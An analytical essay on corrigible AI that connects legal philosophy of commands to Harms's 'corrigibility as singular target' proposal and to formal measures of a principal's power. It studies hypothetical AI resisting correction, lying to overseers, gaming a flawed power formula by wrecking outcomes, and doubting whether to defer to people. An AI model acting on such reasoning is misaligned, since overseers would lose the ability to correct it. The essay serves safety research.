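A person can also get plans from somebody else. The legal philosopher Hart (1997), in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, examines what a speaker tries to achieve by giving a command. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's remark that someone who gives a command expects the other person to act for no reason besides the speaker's will. According to Hart, the kind of reason a command is meant to provide has two features.

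The reason a command is meant to give is content-independent, meaning that it does not depend on what the act is or achieves. If a man shuts a window because he is cold, the cold gives him no reason to polish his boots. If an officer orders him to shut the window and then to polish his boots, the order is meant to be his reason both times, although the two acts have nothing in common. Promises are similar, since people can promise to do unrelated things.

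The other feature is that the reason is peremptory, meaning it cuts off deliberation. The officer wants the soldier to stop weighing whether to polish his boots and do it. He does not want him to add the order to a list of considerations for and against, even as the heaviest one. The threat of punishment is a backup in case the soldier won't take the order this way. If he polishes his boots only because he fears the punishment, he has still weighed the costs and benefits.

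The shutdown-seeking robot resembles the frightened soldier because it does what its owner asks only in order to be switched off. Owens's account of obedience in *What is the problem with authority* excludes this kind of compliance. On this account, a person obeys when she complies because she recognises the obligation that the command creates in virtue of its source, not for the other merits of complying.

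Suppose a sergeant orders a recruit to paint a row of stones white. The recruit sees no point in it and would never have thought of it himself. But if he takes the sergeant's words as reasons in Hart's sense, he knows which stones to paint, what colour to use and when to stop. If the sergeant then tells him to scrub the paint off, he knows what to do next. Hart allows that people accept someone's commands as reasons for many different motives, including tradition, hope of reward and a belief that the commands serve everybody's interests. Some may only want to please, or to have the satisfaction of making another person's will their own.

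If the sergeant falls asleep, the recruit is still disposed to obey but has no order to follow. Korsgaard describes a similar situation in discussing the policy of helping people in need. If nobody needs help, the policy remains consistent and "merely gives one nothing to do". The recruit won't stand among the stones for long, though, because he wants to eat and to write a letter home, and neither desire came from the sergeant.

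His motive for obeying may also give him something to do. If he obeys because he likes to please the sergeant, he can look for another job that would please him. If he believes that orders serve the regiment, he can think about what the regiment needs. But if he is simply disposed to do whatever the sergeant orders, with no further aim, that disposition gives him no guidance when the sergeant is silent.

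### Raz's condition

Hart credits Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, with helping him to see the importance of this. Raz writes of exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. On his account, a legitimate order replaces the subject's own weighing of the considerations it is meant to settle. Suppose a doctor considers a patient's age, weight and other medicines, then tells her to take two tablets a day. If the patient treated the instruction as one more consideration and then adjusted the dose for her age, she would be counting her age twice.

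Giving up one's own judgement in this way needs a justification. Raz holds that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by relying on her own judgement. Raz also holds that the directives should be based on those reasons. The patient had reason to look after her health before she met the doctor, and his instructions help her do so. That gives her no comparable reason to accept his advice on whom to marry.

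In a sentence Owens quotes, Raz says that people with authority impose new duties on others simply by expressing an intention to do so. Under his condition, these duties must serve reasons the subjects already had. Hart describes how a command can work on someone who accepts it, which may happen in a criminal gang as easily as in a hospital, whereas Raz asks when a person is right to accept it.

The condition also matters in practice. If the patient cannot reach the doctor, she can still act for the sake of her health. If he prescribes a drug that she knows she is allergic to, she has a reason to tell him so. The recruit who obeys with no further aim has no goal to act on when orders are unavailable and no reason to point out a mistaken order.

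### From people to a corrigible machine

None of these works discusses corrigible AI, but a constraint such as "do nothing that obstructs correction" works rather like Kant's test. Someone has to propose an option before the test can permit it or rule it out. Kant's agent has desires, which give him options to consider and a reason to act on them if the test allows. A man who wants money and finds that he may not keep the deposit can look for an honest way to earn some.

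A purely corrigible robot has no such desires. Its owner can give it an option to test by ordering coffee. Fetching coffee passes the test, but the robot still has no reason to prefer it to standing still. It would have one if it treated her orders as Hart describes, as reasons that hold whatever she orders and that end its own deliberation. The content of its decisions would then come from her, and she could direct it in as much detail as the sergeant directs the recruit.

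When she fell asleep, such a robot would be in the recruit's position, but without his hunger or his letter to write. A peremptory reason would also be dangerous when she ordered it to unplug the humming box, because a robot that stopped deliberating as soon as it heard the order wouldn't consider what would happen to the cellar. On Raz's account, a subject who already had a reason to keep the cellar dry would have grounds to warn her. Raz does not think that all reasons depend on what the subject wants, so he could say that the flood counts against unplugging the pump even for a robot that doesn't care about floods. But a robot built to care only about correction would not act on that reason.

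Kant's defenders have other ways to give the formal law content, but they suit a corrigible machine badly. If its designers gave the robot the formula of humanity, it would have a reason to protect the owner from harm, but it would also have a second terminal goal and might resist her for her own good. Korsgaard suggests that any will has some purposes just by being a will, such as pursuing its ends effectively and being free to adopt new ones. If that were true of machines, even a purely corrigible robot would have something to work for, but it would also have a reason to protect its own power to act, which is the incentive Soares and colleagues wanted to remove.

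Hegel's problem with redescription also applies here. A robot that serves coffee to keep its owner away from the button could describe the act as just serving coffee. Kantians advise testing the maxim one is really acting on. That advice suits someone examining her own motives, but the robot's owner has to judge its motives from outside.

The dispute over Kant does not settle whether corrigibility is empty. Corrigibility, unlike Kant's law, concerns identifiable people and particular things they do to the machine, so it clearly has content when someone tries to switch the machine off. Even if Hegel is right that Kant's law is empty, it does not follow that corrigibility is too. But the best defence of Kant, that people come to the test with desires of their own, does not help an agent designed to desire only to accept correction. Its defenders have to show that this desire itself includes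 a reason to follow orders. That may depend on what counts as a correction, since an owner who says "coffee" to an idle robot could be correcting its idleness.

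## Corrigibility as the only goal: can obedience be derived?

In his defence of pure corrigibility, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats an order as a kind of correction. He published the proposal in 2024 as a series of essays, which he introduces in *0. CAST* (Corrigibility as Singular Target). In 2025, Potham and Harms turned the proposal into a research plan for large AI models.

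### What the proposal asks for

Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to give its principal the power to fix its flaws and mistakes. A household robot with this goal must leave its off switch alone and also help its owner understand what it is doing, so that she can spot a fault and fix it. Potham and Harms want the principal to control the AI's design, its goals, and its actions and their consequences. The AI should report possible flaws without being asked, and ask for advice before it does anything irreversible or ambiguous. It should not want to protect any goal except corrigibility.

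Everything else the robot pursues is then a means to accepting correction. It gets out of the way of a speeding car because its owner would find it hard to correct if it were wrecked. If it fetches coffee, it does so because that somehow helps her correct it.

Harms compares his description of corrigibility to a checksum, a short code that a computer uses to confirm it has copied a file correctly. People who already understand corrigibility can check their understanding against the description, but a newcomer could easily misread it. He therefore explains corrigibility through stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince. Potham and Harms reuse many of the stories, without the names, as training examples that they label right or wrong.

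### The case against a second goal

Designers have usually tried to give an AI a useful goal and also make it corrigible. Harms objects that the useful goal still gives the AI the usual incentive to resist changes. In his example, an AI that cares 60 per cent about paperclips and 40 per cent about staples may decide to make only paperclips, but it will keep its interest in staples in case they become easier to get.

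Suppose designers train the household robot to be ethical and corrigible in equal measure. Training is imprecise, so the robot will probably learn a version of ethics with some errors. When its owner tries to fix them, the robot's corrigibility gives it a reason to let her, but its ethics gives it a reason to stop her, because they aren't errors by the ethics it learned. It might then lie to her for reasons it considers ethical. Harms thinks whether this happens depends on the goals, their weights and what the situation rewards.

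He is wary even of second goals that look like parts of corrigibility, such as shutting down immediately on request. Suppose an AI is repairing a spaceship's life-support system when the captain tells it to deactivate. If immediate shutdown is a separate goal, the AI stops at once and the crew may die. If its only goal is to keep the captain in control, it mentions the life support and offers to put it back together first. This is better for the crew, but it lets the AI judge when a shutdown can wait, and a faulty AI could judge badly.

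Harms hopes that if corrigibility is an AI's only goal, errors in training will shrink. A mostly corrigible robot lets its owner change it in most situations, so if she wants it to be fully corrigible, she can probably make it so. He calls this an attractor basin because slightly wrong versions of the goal tend to move towards the right one. He also describes an opposing force. An agent that learns to be competent learns to protect itself from interference, and it may resist its principal in the same way. There is little evidence for either effect. Potham and Harms present the basin as a hypothesis, and in 2024 Harms knew of no published experiment that had shown the opposing force.

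A commenter on Harms's first essay wants separate safety rules as insurance. If designers get corrigibility slightly wrong, the AI's faulty goal might lead it to do something terrible. The commenter would want such an AI to limit its impact and shut down on request, whatever else it cared about. Another commenter suggests that the principal could give these rules as standing orders, which she could later withdraw. This avoids a second terminal goal but provides little insurance, since an AI with a faulty version of corrigibility may also have a faulty reason to follow standing orders. As a backup, Harms wants an off switch that cuts the power, so that stopping the AI doesn't depend on its goals.

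### An apple in Minecraft

In one of Harms's examples of training data, the principal tells an agent in the computer game Minecraft to collect an apple, and the agent does. The commenter who wanted insurance asked why an agent whose only terminal goal was corrigibility would do this. The commenter could think of only one motive, and found it far-fetched. The agent might collect the apple to match the researchers' idea of a corrigible agent, so that their project would go well and the agent would gain more say in how they improved it.

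The commenter also put a dilemma to Harms. If a perfectly corrigible agent only examines itself and helps people fix it, it will be useless for anything else, such as curing cancer, and might as well do nothing until somebody comes to repair it. If it can do other things, it may have other goals, many of them bad, that it doesn't want to lose.

Harms replied that obedience emerges from corrigibility. An agent acts when it moves its body, and an order is an attempt to fix that action, meaning to make it one way rather than another. If the agent fetches an apple when the principal tells it to, she has a power over its behaviour that she would lack if it ignored her. The agent could work on a cure for cancer for the same reason, without having a second terminal goal.

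Cora reasons this way when Prince tells her to draw pictures of cats. She considers whether cat pictures have nothing to do with his power to correct her, so it doesn't matter if she draws any, but rejects this because his spoken commands are part of that power. After checking for harmful side effects, she starts to draw and warns him that the work will probably use up some of the art supplies.

As an argument, the reply runs:

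1. The agent's only terminal goal is that its principal has the power to correct its flaws and mistakes, including mistakes in what it does.
2. An order is an attempt to correct what the agent is doing.
3. A way of giving corrections provides power only if the corrections change what the agent does.
4. If the agent ignores an order, the principal therefore has less power to correct it.
5. So the agent has a reason to obey, unless obeying would cost her more of this power in some other way.

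If these steps hold, the third step of the emptiness objection is false for this agent. Once the owner has ordered coffee, fetching it serves the agent's goal better than standing still. This derivation of obedience is also shorter than the commenter's. An agent that obeyed only to impress researchers would have no reason to obey when they weren't looking, whereas Harms's agent treats obedience as part of the power it wants its principal to have.

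Corrigibility gives Cora a reason to obey that resembles the one a command gives in Hart's account in one respect, because it is the same whatever the order is for, whether coffee or cats. But it doesn't cut off deliberation, so Cora still checks for side effects before she picks up a pencil.

### Whose mistakes?

Harms uses "mistake" in an unusual way, since Cora was doing nothing wrong by not drawing cats before Prince asked for them. If a mistake is anything the principal would rather have otherwise, then a goal of helping her fix mistakes covers all her preferences from the start. Obedience would follow, but only because the definition already made the agent care about what she wants. Another commenter similarly worried that if obedience is part of corrigibility, the concept seems to inherit all the complexity of human preferences, even though Harms had recommended it for its simplicity.

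Harms answers that obedience follows from the goal and is not part of its definition. The agent wants its principal to be able to bring things about, but does not want those things for their own sake. Even if it were certain that she wanted a cure for cancer, it would want her to be able to have cancer cured if she chose, and would not itself want to cure cancer.

Harms illustrates the difference with Alice, who has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. One day, when she is sad, she sends her AI agent out for groceries without mentioning ice cream. A sale leaves the agent with money to spare, and it thinks she would want ice cream if she were there. A commenter guessed that an agent that fully shared her values would buy it, while a corrigible one would not, and Harms agreed. So a mistake by the corrigible agent can't simply be anything Alice would want done differently, since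 the agent follows her orders rather than her unspoken wishes.

The argument doesn't need the word "mistake", only the premise that the principal's power should cover the agent's actions as well as its design. The conclusion depends mostly on this premise. Suppose the household robot's goal covered only its software and its off switch. It could then ignore the order for coffee while leaving the owner free to reprogram it to make coffee. She could still correct it, though slowly and with some effort. Harms rejects this narrower goal because he thinks an agent that accepted changes to its structure but not to its actions would not be obedient or careful enough.

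That is a good reason for designers to include power over actions, but by including it they build something very close to obedience into the goal. The agent derives for itself only how to apply that goal: why an order for cat pictures matters, when to ask a question first, and what to do if an order would damage its principal's control.

Potham and Harms propose training a model for pure corrigibility, giving it detailed instructions for dealing with other people, and then testing whether it puts a new, conflicting instruction first. Success would show that the model obeys its principal, but not how much of that obedience it had derived from corrigibility. The training stories already label obedience as correct, so the model could have learned to value obedience for its own sake. Obedience would then be the sort of second terminal goal that Harms wants to avoid.

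### A refusal that nobody notices

Cora believes that ignoring even one command would take power from Prince. Suppose the owner tells the household robot to polish the silver in a drawer she never opens, then forgets the order. If the robot skips the job, she will still give it orders and it will still obey them. If her power is what she can get the robot to do from now on, she has lost almost none of it.

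The fourth step is more convincing if her power also includes control over what the robot is doing now. She has power over the silver only if telling the robot to polish it gets the silver polished. When the robot ignores her, her order fails, whether or not she finds out.

The robot's general policy matters too. If it skips jobs whenever she won't notice, it has a fault that she can't see. A corrigible agent should tell her about its faults, and then its refusals would no longer go unnoticed. But the robot could confess without obeying. It could tell her every evening which jobs it had skipped and invite her to repeat any order she still cared about. She would then know everything, and she could insist. If the robot cares only about her future power, the drawbacks of this arrangement are some lost time and annoyance, and a small gain elsewhere, such as an extra hour spent testing its stop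 circuit, might outweigh them. To rule this out, the goal has to give a good deal of weight to her control over the present act.

### Orders that reduce the principal's power

The owner might also say, "From now on, ignore everything I tell you." If the robot obeys, she loses the use of spoken commands. If it refuses, she has no power over it this time. Suppose the robot decided only by counting the orders it would obey, and expected her to give ten a day for the next ten years. It would refuse, because obeying this one order would mean ignoring about 36,500 later ones.

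In Harms's stories, Cora doesn't reason like this. Prince, caught in a version of the trolley problem, orders her to sacrifice him to save five other people. She checks two or three times that he is thinking clearly, reminds him that he won't be able to correct her afterwards, and then does it. Harms explains that she puts responding to Prince in the present ahead of long-term considerations. In another story, Prince tells her to treat his friend Harry as a principal too. She warns him that this seems a very bad idea by her values, since she would be less able to empower him in particular. Once she has made sure that he means it, she obeys.

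Putting the principal's present orders first also protects her from being empowered against her will. Harms describes an agent that tries to give its principal as much power as possible over the long run. It might make her superintelligent, whether or not she wanted that, and make her dictator of the galaxy before it let her switch it off. An agent that put her present orders first would stop when she told it to.

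The phrase "empower the principal" doesn't specify when the principal's power counts, so deriving obedience from it requires some rule about time. The agent can't ignore the future, because several of the good things Cora does are meant to increase what Prince can do later. Harms later looked for a formula for the principal's power that would make the goal more precise.

### What the agent does without orders

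At the start of one story, Cora can't speak English, but Prince can. If she learns it, he will be able to correct her in words. But learning uses energy that he might need for something else, and knowing English could be a flaw that she can't undo, though she thinks this very unlikely. She decides to learn it when there is energy to spare. As soon as she can, she tells him what she is doing and offers to try to forget English if he thinks learning it is a mistake.

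She also finds a candle burning in an empty room. Prince can have it relit if he wanted it burning, but the wax can't be recovered once it burns, so she blows it out and tells him, in case he had a reason for burning it just then. Later she sees a rusty nail sticking out of the garage wall. She reasons that it could injure or kill Prince, which would leave him unable to correct her. She makes sure that she can put the nail back, then removes it, stores it safely and tells him.

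None of these acts follows an order, but in each case the goal ranks one option above another. Harms thinks the goal can always do this. He argues that an agent can never finish being corrigible, because it could put any spare time, money or computing power into being a little more open or more careful. He challenged a commenter to name a situation in which an agent had spare resources but couldn't use them this way. In his own example, an agent with time to think while out shopping should look for ways to empower its principal and to avoid acting on aims that differ from hers. At home, Cora reads through her journal for decisions that Prince might want to correct.

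An agent that always has something to do for its principal can be tiresome. Cora follows Prince while he tries to relax after a stressful week, because she wants him to notice her flaws. She leaves him in peace only after he explains that he needs rest in order to correct her well. Soares and colleagues worried about an agent that wasted resources on checking that it would obey. Harms's agent has some reason to use fewer resources, since it can't recover those it uses and its principal may need them. Cora at first cuts her consumption to 80 per cent of its usual level. She doesn't cut further because that would make her slow and less able to help Prince, and she then asks him whether the balance is right.

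Potham and Harms also label some unprompted acts as wrong, and it is not always easy to see how the goal separates them from the right ones:

| What the agent does without an order | How this could help the principal correct it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Closes an open refrigerator and reports it | She can warm food later, but cannot unspoil it | Right |
| Removes a rusty nail and reports it | She is less likely to be injured and unable to give corrections | Right |
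| Does research that could make her rich | She would have more attention to spare for the agent | Right |
| Goes out and buys her favourite foods | She would not be too hungry to notice mistakes | Wrong |

Potham and Harms explain that the agent may suggest a trip to the shop but shouldn't make the trip on its principal's behalf. Yet removing the nail is also acting on her behalf, for a similar reason. Buying groceries costs money and affects more people than pulling out a nail. The research stays at home until she decides to use it. These differences may explain the labels, but an agent would have to know how much weight to give them.

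Harms often fills the gap by making Cora cautious by nature. She puts a book back on the shelf because she is conservative, although he grants that it isn't obvious whether this gives Prince any power. Caution matters more in a story about Prince's drinking, which makes him less able to correct her on Friday nights and may shorten his life. Cora could secretly give him a drug that removes his desire for alcohol. This would immediately empower him, and she expects he would later approve. She decides against it because such schemes often have bad consequences and because it might actually shift power from him to her. Instead, she offers him the drug openly, and he refuses.

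These are sensible reasons, but she doesn't show that drugging him would leave him with less power overall. Her aversion to manipulation decides the question. If that aversion is part of what "empowering" means, the goal is more complicated than it first appeared, and if it is a separate disposition, the agent is no longer purely corrigible. One commenter found the individual stories helpful but did not see what made them parts of a single idea. Harms thinks they do form a single idea, and he proposes testing this by checking whether people who claim to understand corrigibility mostly agree about what Cora would do in a new situation.

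### Honesty without kindness

Honesty towards the principal follows fairly directly from the goal, because a principal can't reliably correct an AI if he has false beliefs about what it did. Cora throws away a crumpled piece of paper that turns out to be Prince's notes. When he asks, she admits that she threw it away and says that she didn't crumple it. This argument doesn't extend to honesty towards other people. When armed men come looking for Prince, Cora misleads them. She avoids an outright lie mainly because she might have misread the situation and because lying could make Prince trust her less.

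The goal protects Prince in a similarly limited way. It gives Cora a reason to keep him alive and able to think, and she also wants to spare his guests permanent injuries because nobody can reverse them. It gives her no reason to care about strangers. While looking for ways to make money, she discovers that rice flour is a cheap and effective treatment for stomach ulcers, but she doesn't mention it to Prince because she sees no profit in it. When he asks why she kept quiet about something of such humanitarian value, she says she doesn't care about humanitarian value. He then orders her to tell him about such things in future.

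Harms accepts that kindness does not follow from corrigibility. In one of the training stories, a principal tells the agent to kick a puppy, and the agent asks why instead of complying. Potham and Harms label this wrong. They also label it wrong for an agent to donate tinned food it was ordered to throw away, or to give elderly patients longer appointments when its task was to shorten waiting times. A corrigible agent will even kill a burglar if its principal insists, though it first warns her that she won't be able to undo this and suggests disabling him instead.

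These omissions are deliberate, because an agent that cared about puppies would have a goal to defend against its principal. But the agent is then only as decent as its principal, and Harms thinks misuse is probably the proposal's greatest flaw. He imagines the principal as a small group of wise and benevolent people, perhaps five chosen by governments. One commenter thinks this might be a dealbreaker, because he doesn't trust governments to choose them and isn't sure he could name five such people himself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms called the project extremely dangerous and said he didn't recommend it, though he also expressed some hope for it.

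### Would a thoughtful agent keep this goal?

An agent might understand the argument for obedience and still come to doubt that it should care about correction. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a competent thinker should be uncertain about the nature of values, because philosophers disagree about it. There may be an objective morality, which people often get wrong. Or an agent's real values may be those it would hold after full reflection, in which case an AI's might differ from ours. An AI that took these possibilities seriously couldn't be sure that it was right to serve us. It might prefer to gather resources, avoid moral catastrophes and decide how to use the resources once it had solved moral philosophy.

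The essay's last paragraph applies this to corrigibility. People are not very good at strategy or philosophy, so a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who were wrong about very important matters. If the AI were more competent than they were, deferring to them would be hard to justify. Raz's condition for authority would support this, because following their directives would not help the AI act better on its own reasons.

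One reply in the comments on *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* grants that corrigibility causes trouble if it means obeying as a limb obeys a brain, and the limb is cleverer than the brain. But the commenter prefers to think of a corrigible agent as valuing a certain kind of relationship with its principal for its own sake. On this view, an agent gets better at that relationship as it becomes more competent, so competence and corrigibility don't conflict.

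This is a good answer for an agent that really has the goal. Cora never assumed that Prince was wise. If she learns that he is often wrong, she knows his corrections may be bad, but she still values his ability to make them just as much. The essay, however, assumes an AI whose philosophical beliefs can change its motives, and its author expects AI to be like this for the foreseeable future. A model that learned its values from human writing might respond to moral arguments even if its designers tried to train it to care only about correction.

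They could try to train that responsiveness away. Potham and Harms include a story in which the agent uses its free time to develop a more correct and consistent morality, and they label it wrong. The essay warns that such training may distort an AI's philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. Another commenter suggests having one system do the philosophy while a separate tool follows instructions. That might help in a laboratory, but Harms eventually wants to make his agent superintelligent, and it would be hard to keep such an agent from thinking about ethics.

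### The three test situations

When the owner orders coffee, the purely corrigible robot ranks fetching it above standing still, because her order would otherwise have no effect. It first confirms that she wants hot, plain black coffee, and checks that the cup won't burn her and that nobody will mind. If she changes her mind while the robot is on its way, her new order gives it the same kind of reason to stop. The robot's goal gives it a reason to act on her orders, which specify what to do.

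The robot has plenty to do during the hour when she is asleep. It can test its off switch, check its records for mistakes, and leave a write-up for her to find in the morning. It closes the refrigerator if somebody has left it open. It probably leaves the kitchen untidy, since she hasn't asked it to clean and can have that done later. It doesn't wake her to report a trivial flaw, because she corrects the robot better when she has slept.

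The robot also has a reason to warn her about the humming box in the cellar, because she can have the pump plugged in again but can't undo flood damage. Cora does something similar when she finds a toxic by-product building up in a factory that Prince had her build. She expects him to tell her to ignore it, but she explains the options and their likely consequences and leaves the decision to him. If the household robot's owner understands that the cellar will flood and still wants quiet, the robot unplugs the pump. The same goal gives it a reason both to warn her and to obey, which neither the button rule nor the goal of being off could do.

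If the water would also ruin a neighbour's cellar, the robot would mention that too, and unplug the pump if she insisted. It would hesitate longer if the flood might injure her, because it would then have to weigh her power to have this order obeyed against her power to give orders later. In the trolley story, Cora carries out the order even when it leaves Prince with no later power at all. Harms is less sure about a case in which an intruder holds Prince at gunpoint and Prince tells Cora to shut down so that the intruder can alter her to serve the intruder. Prince probably loses control of her if she obeys, but if she refuses, she disregards a direct order and the intruder may shoot him. Harms doesn't know which choice is corrigible and doesn't expect everyone to agree.

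## A formula for the principal's power, and how it failed

Cora chooses between options by how much power each leaves Prince, but Harms's stories rely on her good judgement to compare them. A formula could make the comparison exact and would show what the goal needs in order to rank options. Harms published one in 2024 as part of the same series, but withdrew it in 2025 after finding that an agent could get the highest score by ruining everything its principal might care about.

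### What the formula measures

Harms starts from the idea that a person has power over something if her values shape it through her actions. In his example, servants bring dinner to a queen called Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. The servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 per cent of the time. On average, dinner is worth 44.5 to her. If someone with random tastes did the ordering, it would be worth 13.3 to her, the average of her three values. Harms subtracts this baseline and gets a power of about 31. Her power would be about 57 if the servants always brought what she ordered.

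Suppose the servants instead ignore her orders, read her face and bring her favourite every night. She eats well, but her actions make no difference, so Harms thinks her power should be zero. He had first tried comparing her action with the null action. On that measure, Alice would have a great deal of power if an AI watched her body language and rearranged the world to suit her as soon as she did anything at all. To avoid this, his formula includes cases in which a person acts on values that are not her own:

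power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the situation, E means an average, and v(d) is the number that a value system v gives to an outcome d. To work out either average, one draws two value systems, v and v′, separately and at random from a fixed distribution that Harms calls Q. The two terms then use them differently:

| | Values her action expresses | Values she holds | Values that score the outcome |
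|---|---|---|---|
| First term | v | v′ | v |
| Subtracted term | v′ | v′ | v |

The first term is the expected value of the outcome when the principal acts as if she held the values used to score it, whatever values she actually holds. The subtracted term is the expected value when she holds and acts on other values from Q. Alice's face-reading servants respond only to v′, the values she holds in both terms, so the terms cancel and her power is zero. The terms also cancel if an agent makes her order pizza whatever she values, because her order then doesn't reflect her values.

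### An agent that obeys only in imaginary cases

Suppose Q contains two equally likely value systems, one favouring coffee and the other tea. Each assigns 1 to its preferred drink, 0 to the other and −1 to a wrecked house. Orders are always clear, so a person acting on the coffee values asks for coffee.

An obedient household robot makes whatever drink its owner orders. In the first term, that is always the drink v favours, so the average is 1. In the subtracted term, it is the drink v′ favours, which is the same as the one v favours half the time, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The owner's power is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

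A robot that ignores her and always makes coffee gets 0.5 in both terms, which leaves her with a power of 0.

Now suppose a robot can tell what its owner values as well as what she orders. It obeys the order when the two differ and wrecks the house when they match. In the first term, her values and orders match half the time, so the average is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. In the subtracted term they always match, so the average is −1. The owner's power under the formula is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1, twice the score for obedience. Adding more value systems doesn't fix this. With ten equally likely ones, obedience scores 0.9 and this robot scores 1.8.

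Real people mostly act on their own values, so the robot would almost always find a match and wreck the house. It gets its points for obedience in cases that hardly ever happen. The disasters don't reduce its overall score, because they lower the baseline at least as much as they lower the first term.

Harms found the flaw while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. He pointed out that an agent could easily make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into rubbish, and might even torture people. In 2024 he had warned that the formula was surely wrong and that the subtracted term needed more thought, but no reader seems to have noticed how bad the problem was. As far as Harms knows, none of his colleagues at the institute had seriously checked the mathematics. He now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to stand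 for human values.

### Possible repairs

The obvious repair is to drop the subtracted term and maximise the first one. This puts the three robots in the right order:

| Robot | Original formula | First term only | Harms's third variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignores her and makes coffee | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Obeys on a mismatch, otherwise wrecks the house | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Harms still worries about unclear orders. If the principal's words fit many value systems, the agent does best by aiming at whatever most of them favour. Most goals are easier to reach with more money and influence, so the agent might gather power for itself until the principal clarified her orders. It would also have a reason to help her clarify them, for example by giving her a better way to state what she wants. Still, Harms would not call an agent corrigible if it gathers power whenever its orders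 are vague.

His third variant keeps a subtracted term, but in that term it draws the values she holds separately from the values she acts on. The house-wrecking robot is then no longer guaranteed a match in that term, and obedience scores highest of the three. But wrecking the house still scores higher than merely ignoring her. A robot that wrecks it whatever she says scores −1 − (−1) = 0, the same as one that always makes coffee.

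Spiteful obedience scores higher still. Suppose that when she orders coffee, the robot makes it and also destroys all the tea, so that the result is worth −1 under the tea values, and that it does the reverse when she orders tea. It scores 1 − 0 = 1, against 0.5 for ordinary obedience. Harms noticed in 2024 that his original formula could favour outcomes that are terrible under other value systems. He objects to the third variant because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't seem to him to capture what power is.

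None of the repairs settles when the principal's power should count, which Cora's stories also left open. Harms considered averaging her power over every moment, but an agent doing this might still treat an early order for paperclips as binding after she had changed her mind. He preferred to put most of the weight on the present but didn't work out exactly how much.

Harms now uses the formalism only as a cautionary tale, but he still thinks pure corrigibility is the most promising target. He never wanted developers to train an AI on the formula, since he trusted well-chosen examples more. The retraction therefore doesn't refute his informal argument for obedience, but that argument now lacks a precise account of what the agent is trying to increase. He has also become less confident about the attractor basin. Two agents may be almost equally corrigible but have very different designs, so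 fixing the last flaws in one might require building a new kind of mind.

### What Q adds to the goal

Suppose the robot maximises only the first term, and its owner mumbles something that could be "coffee" or "tea". If Q gives the coffee values a weight of 0.7, making coffee scores 0.7 and making tea scores 0.3, so the robot makes coffee. If the weights are the other way round, it makes tea, even though the owner and her mumble are the same.

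When her orders are clear, obedience scores 1 whatever the weights are. But if Q gave the tea values no weight, a robot that always made coffee would also score 1, and her order for tea would give it no reason to make any. The original formula depends on Q even more. If Q contained a single value system, v and v′ would always be the same, the two terms would cancel, and every option would score 0, which is the kind of tie the emptiness objection predicts. "Empower the principal" avoids this tie only because somebody has specified a range of things she might value and given each a weight.

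Harms fixed Q in advance because, if it followed the agent's beliefs about the principal, the agent could often raise her measured power by making her values more random. He did not intend Q to forecast what a particular principal wants. He gave simpler value systems more weight, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The agent's conduct still depends on these weights. Designers choose them, and they stay the same whatever the principal says, so they add content to the goal, even though the agent formally has only one goal. A commenter on the retraction suggested replacing Q with a distribution learned from the short-term goals people tend to have. That would probably help with mumbled orders, and it would explicitly build assumptions about what people want into the goal.

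Harms's measure of corrigibility also depends on the principal's values. It multiplies two quantities. The first is how much the agent raises her power compared with doing nothing. The second, which runs from 0 to 1, is how close her actual values, not the ones in Q, stay to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This second factor discourages the agent from brainwashing her when that would raise her power, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid even a conversation about the history of philosophy, and may leave it unable to protect her from other people's manipulation. When a reader complained that the proposal had promised to avoid having to understand human values, Harms conceded that the machine would need at least a rough understanding of them so as not to disturb them.

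### Counting goals without guessing them

Potham, who wrote the research plan with Harms, has since worked on a different measure with Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure a person's power by roughly how many goals she could reach. The AI forms no beliefs about which goals she has, partly because the two researchers think human goals change too much to identify precisely.

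In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a version of the measure from explicit axioms. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which a person would count it as reached. For each goal on a list, the AI estimates the chance that she would reach it if she had that goal, and reduces the estimate for delay. It raises each result to a power greater than 1, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum, which gives an answer in bits. The exponent makes reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. With that exponent, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, which is one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is zero bits.

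One axiom requires the measure to treat all goals on the list alike. Being able to fill the bath with gravel counts as much as being able to have breakfast, provided both are on the list and equally easy. This removes the weights in Q, but the result still depends on how someone draws up the list. Suppose it has eight entries for different teas and one for coffee, and the robot has shelf space for eight teas or eight coffees. Counting only drinks, stocking the teas gives the owner log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and stocking the coffees gives log₂ 1 = 0. A list with eight entries for different coffees and one for tea would reverse the result.

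Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest deriving the list of goals from the AI's model of the world, for instance by counting every possible state as a goal. The choice of goals then depends on how finely the model divides the world. A model that recorded the position of every book but only one fact about the owner's health would contain far more goals about books than about health. In their 2025 paper, they had thought single states too specific to serve as goals, partly because the measure would behave badly when someone refined the model.

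An older measure, "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is defined without goals. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world, or roughly how much her choices can determine which state comes about. But it also depends on which states count as different in the model. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple one-step choice, their measure is never lower than channel capacity if every final state is a goal, the exponent is 1 and the person is fully rational.

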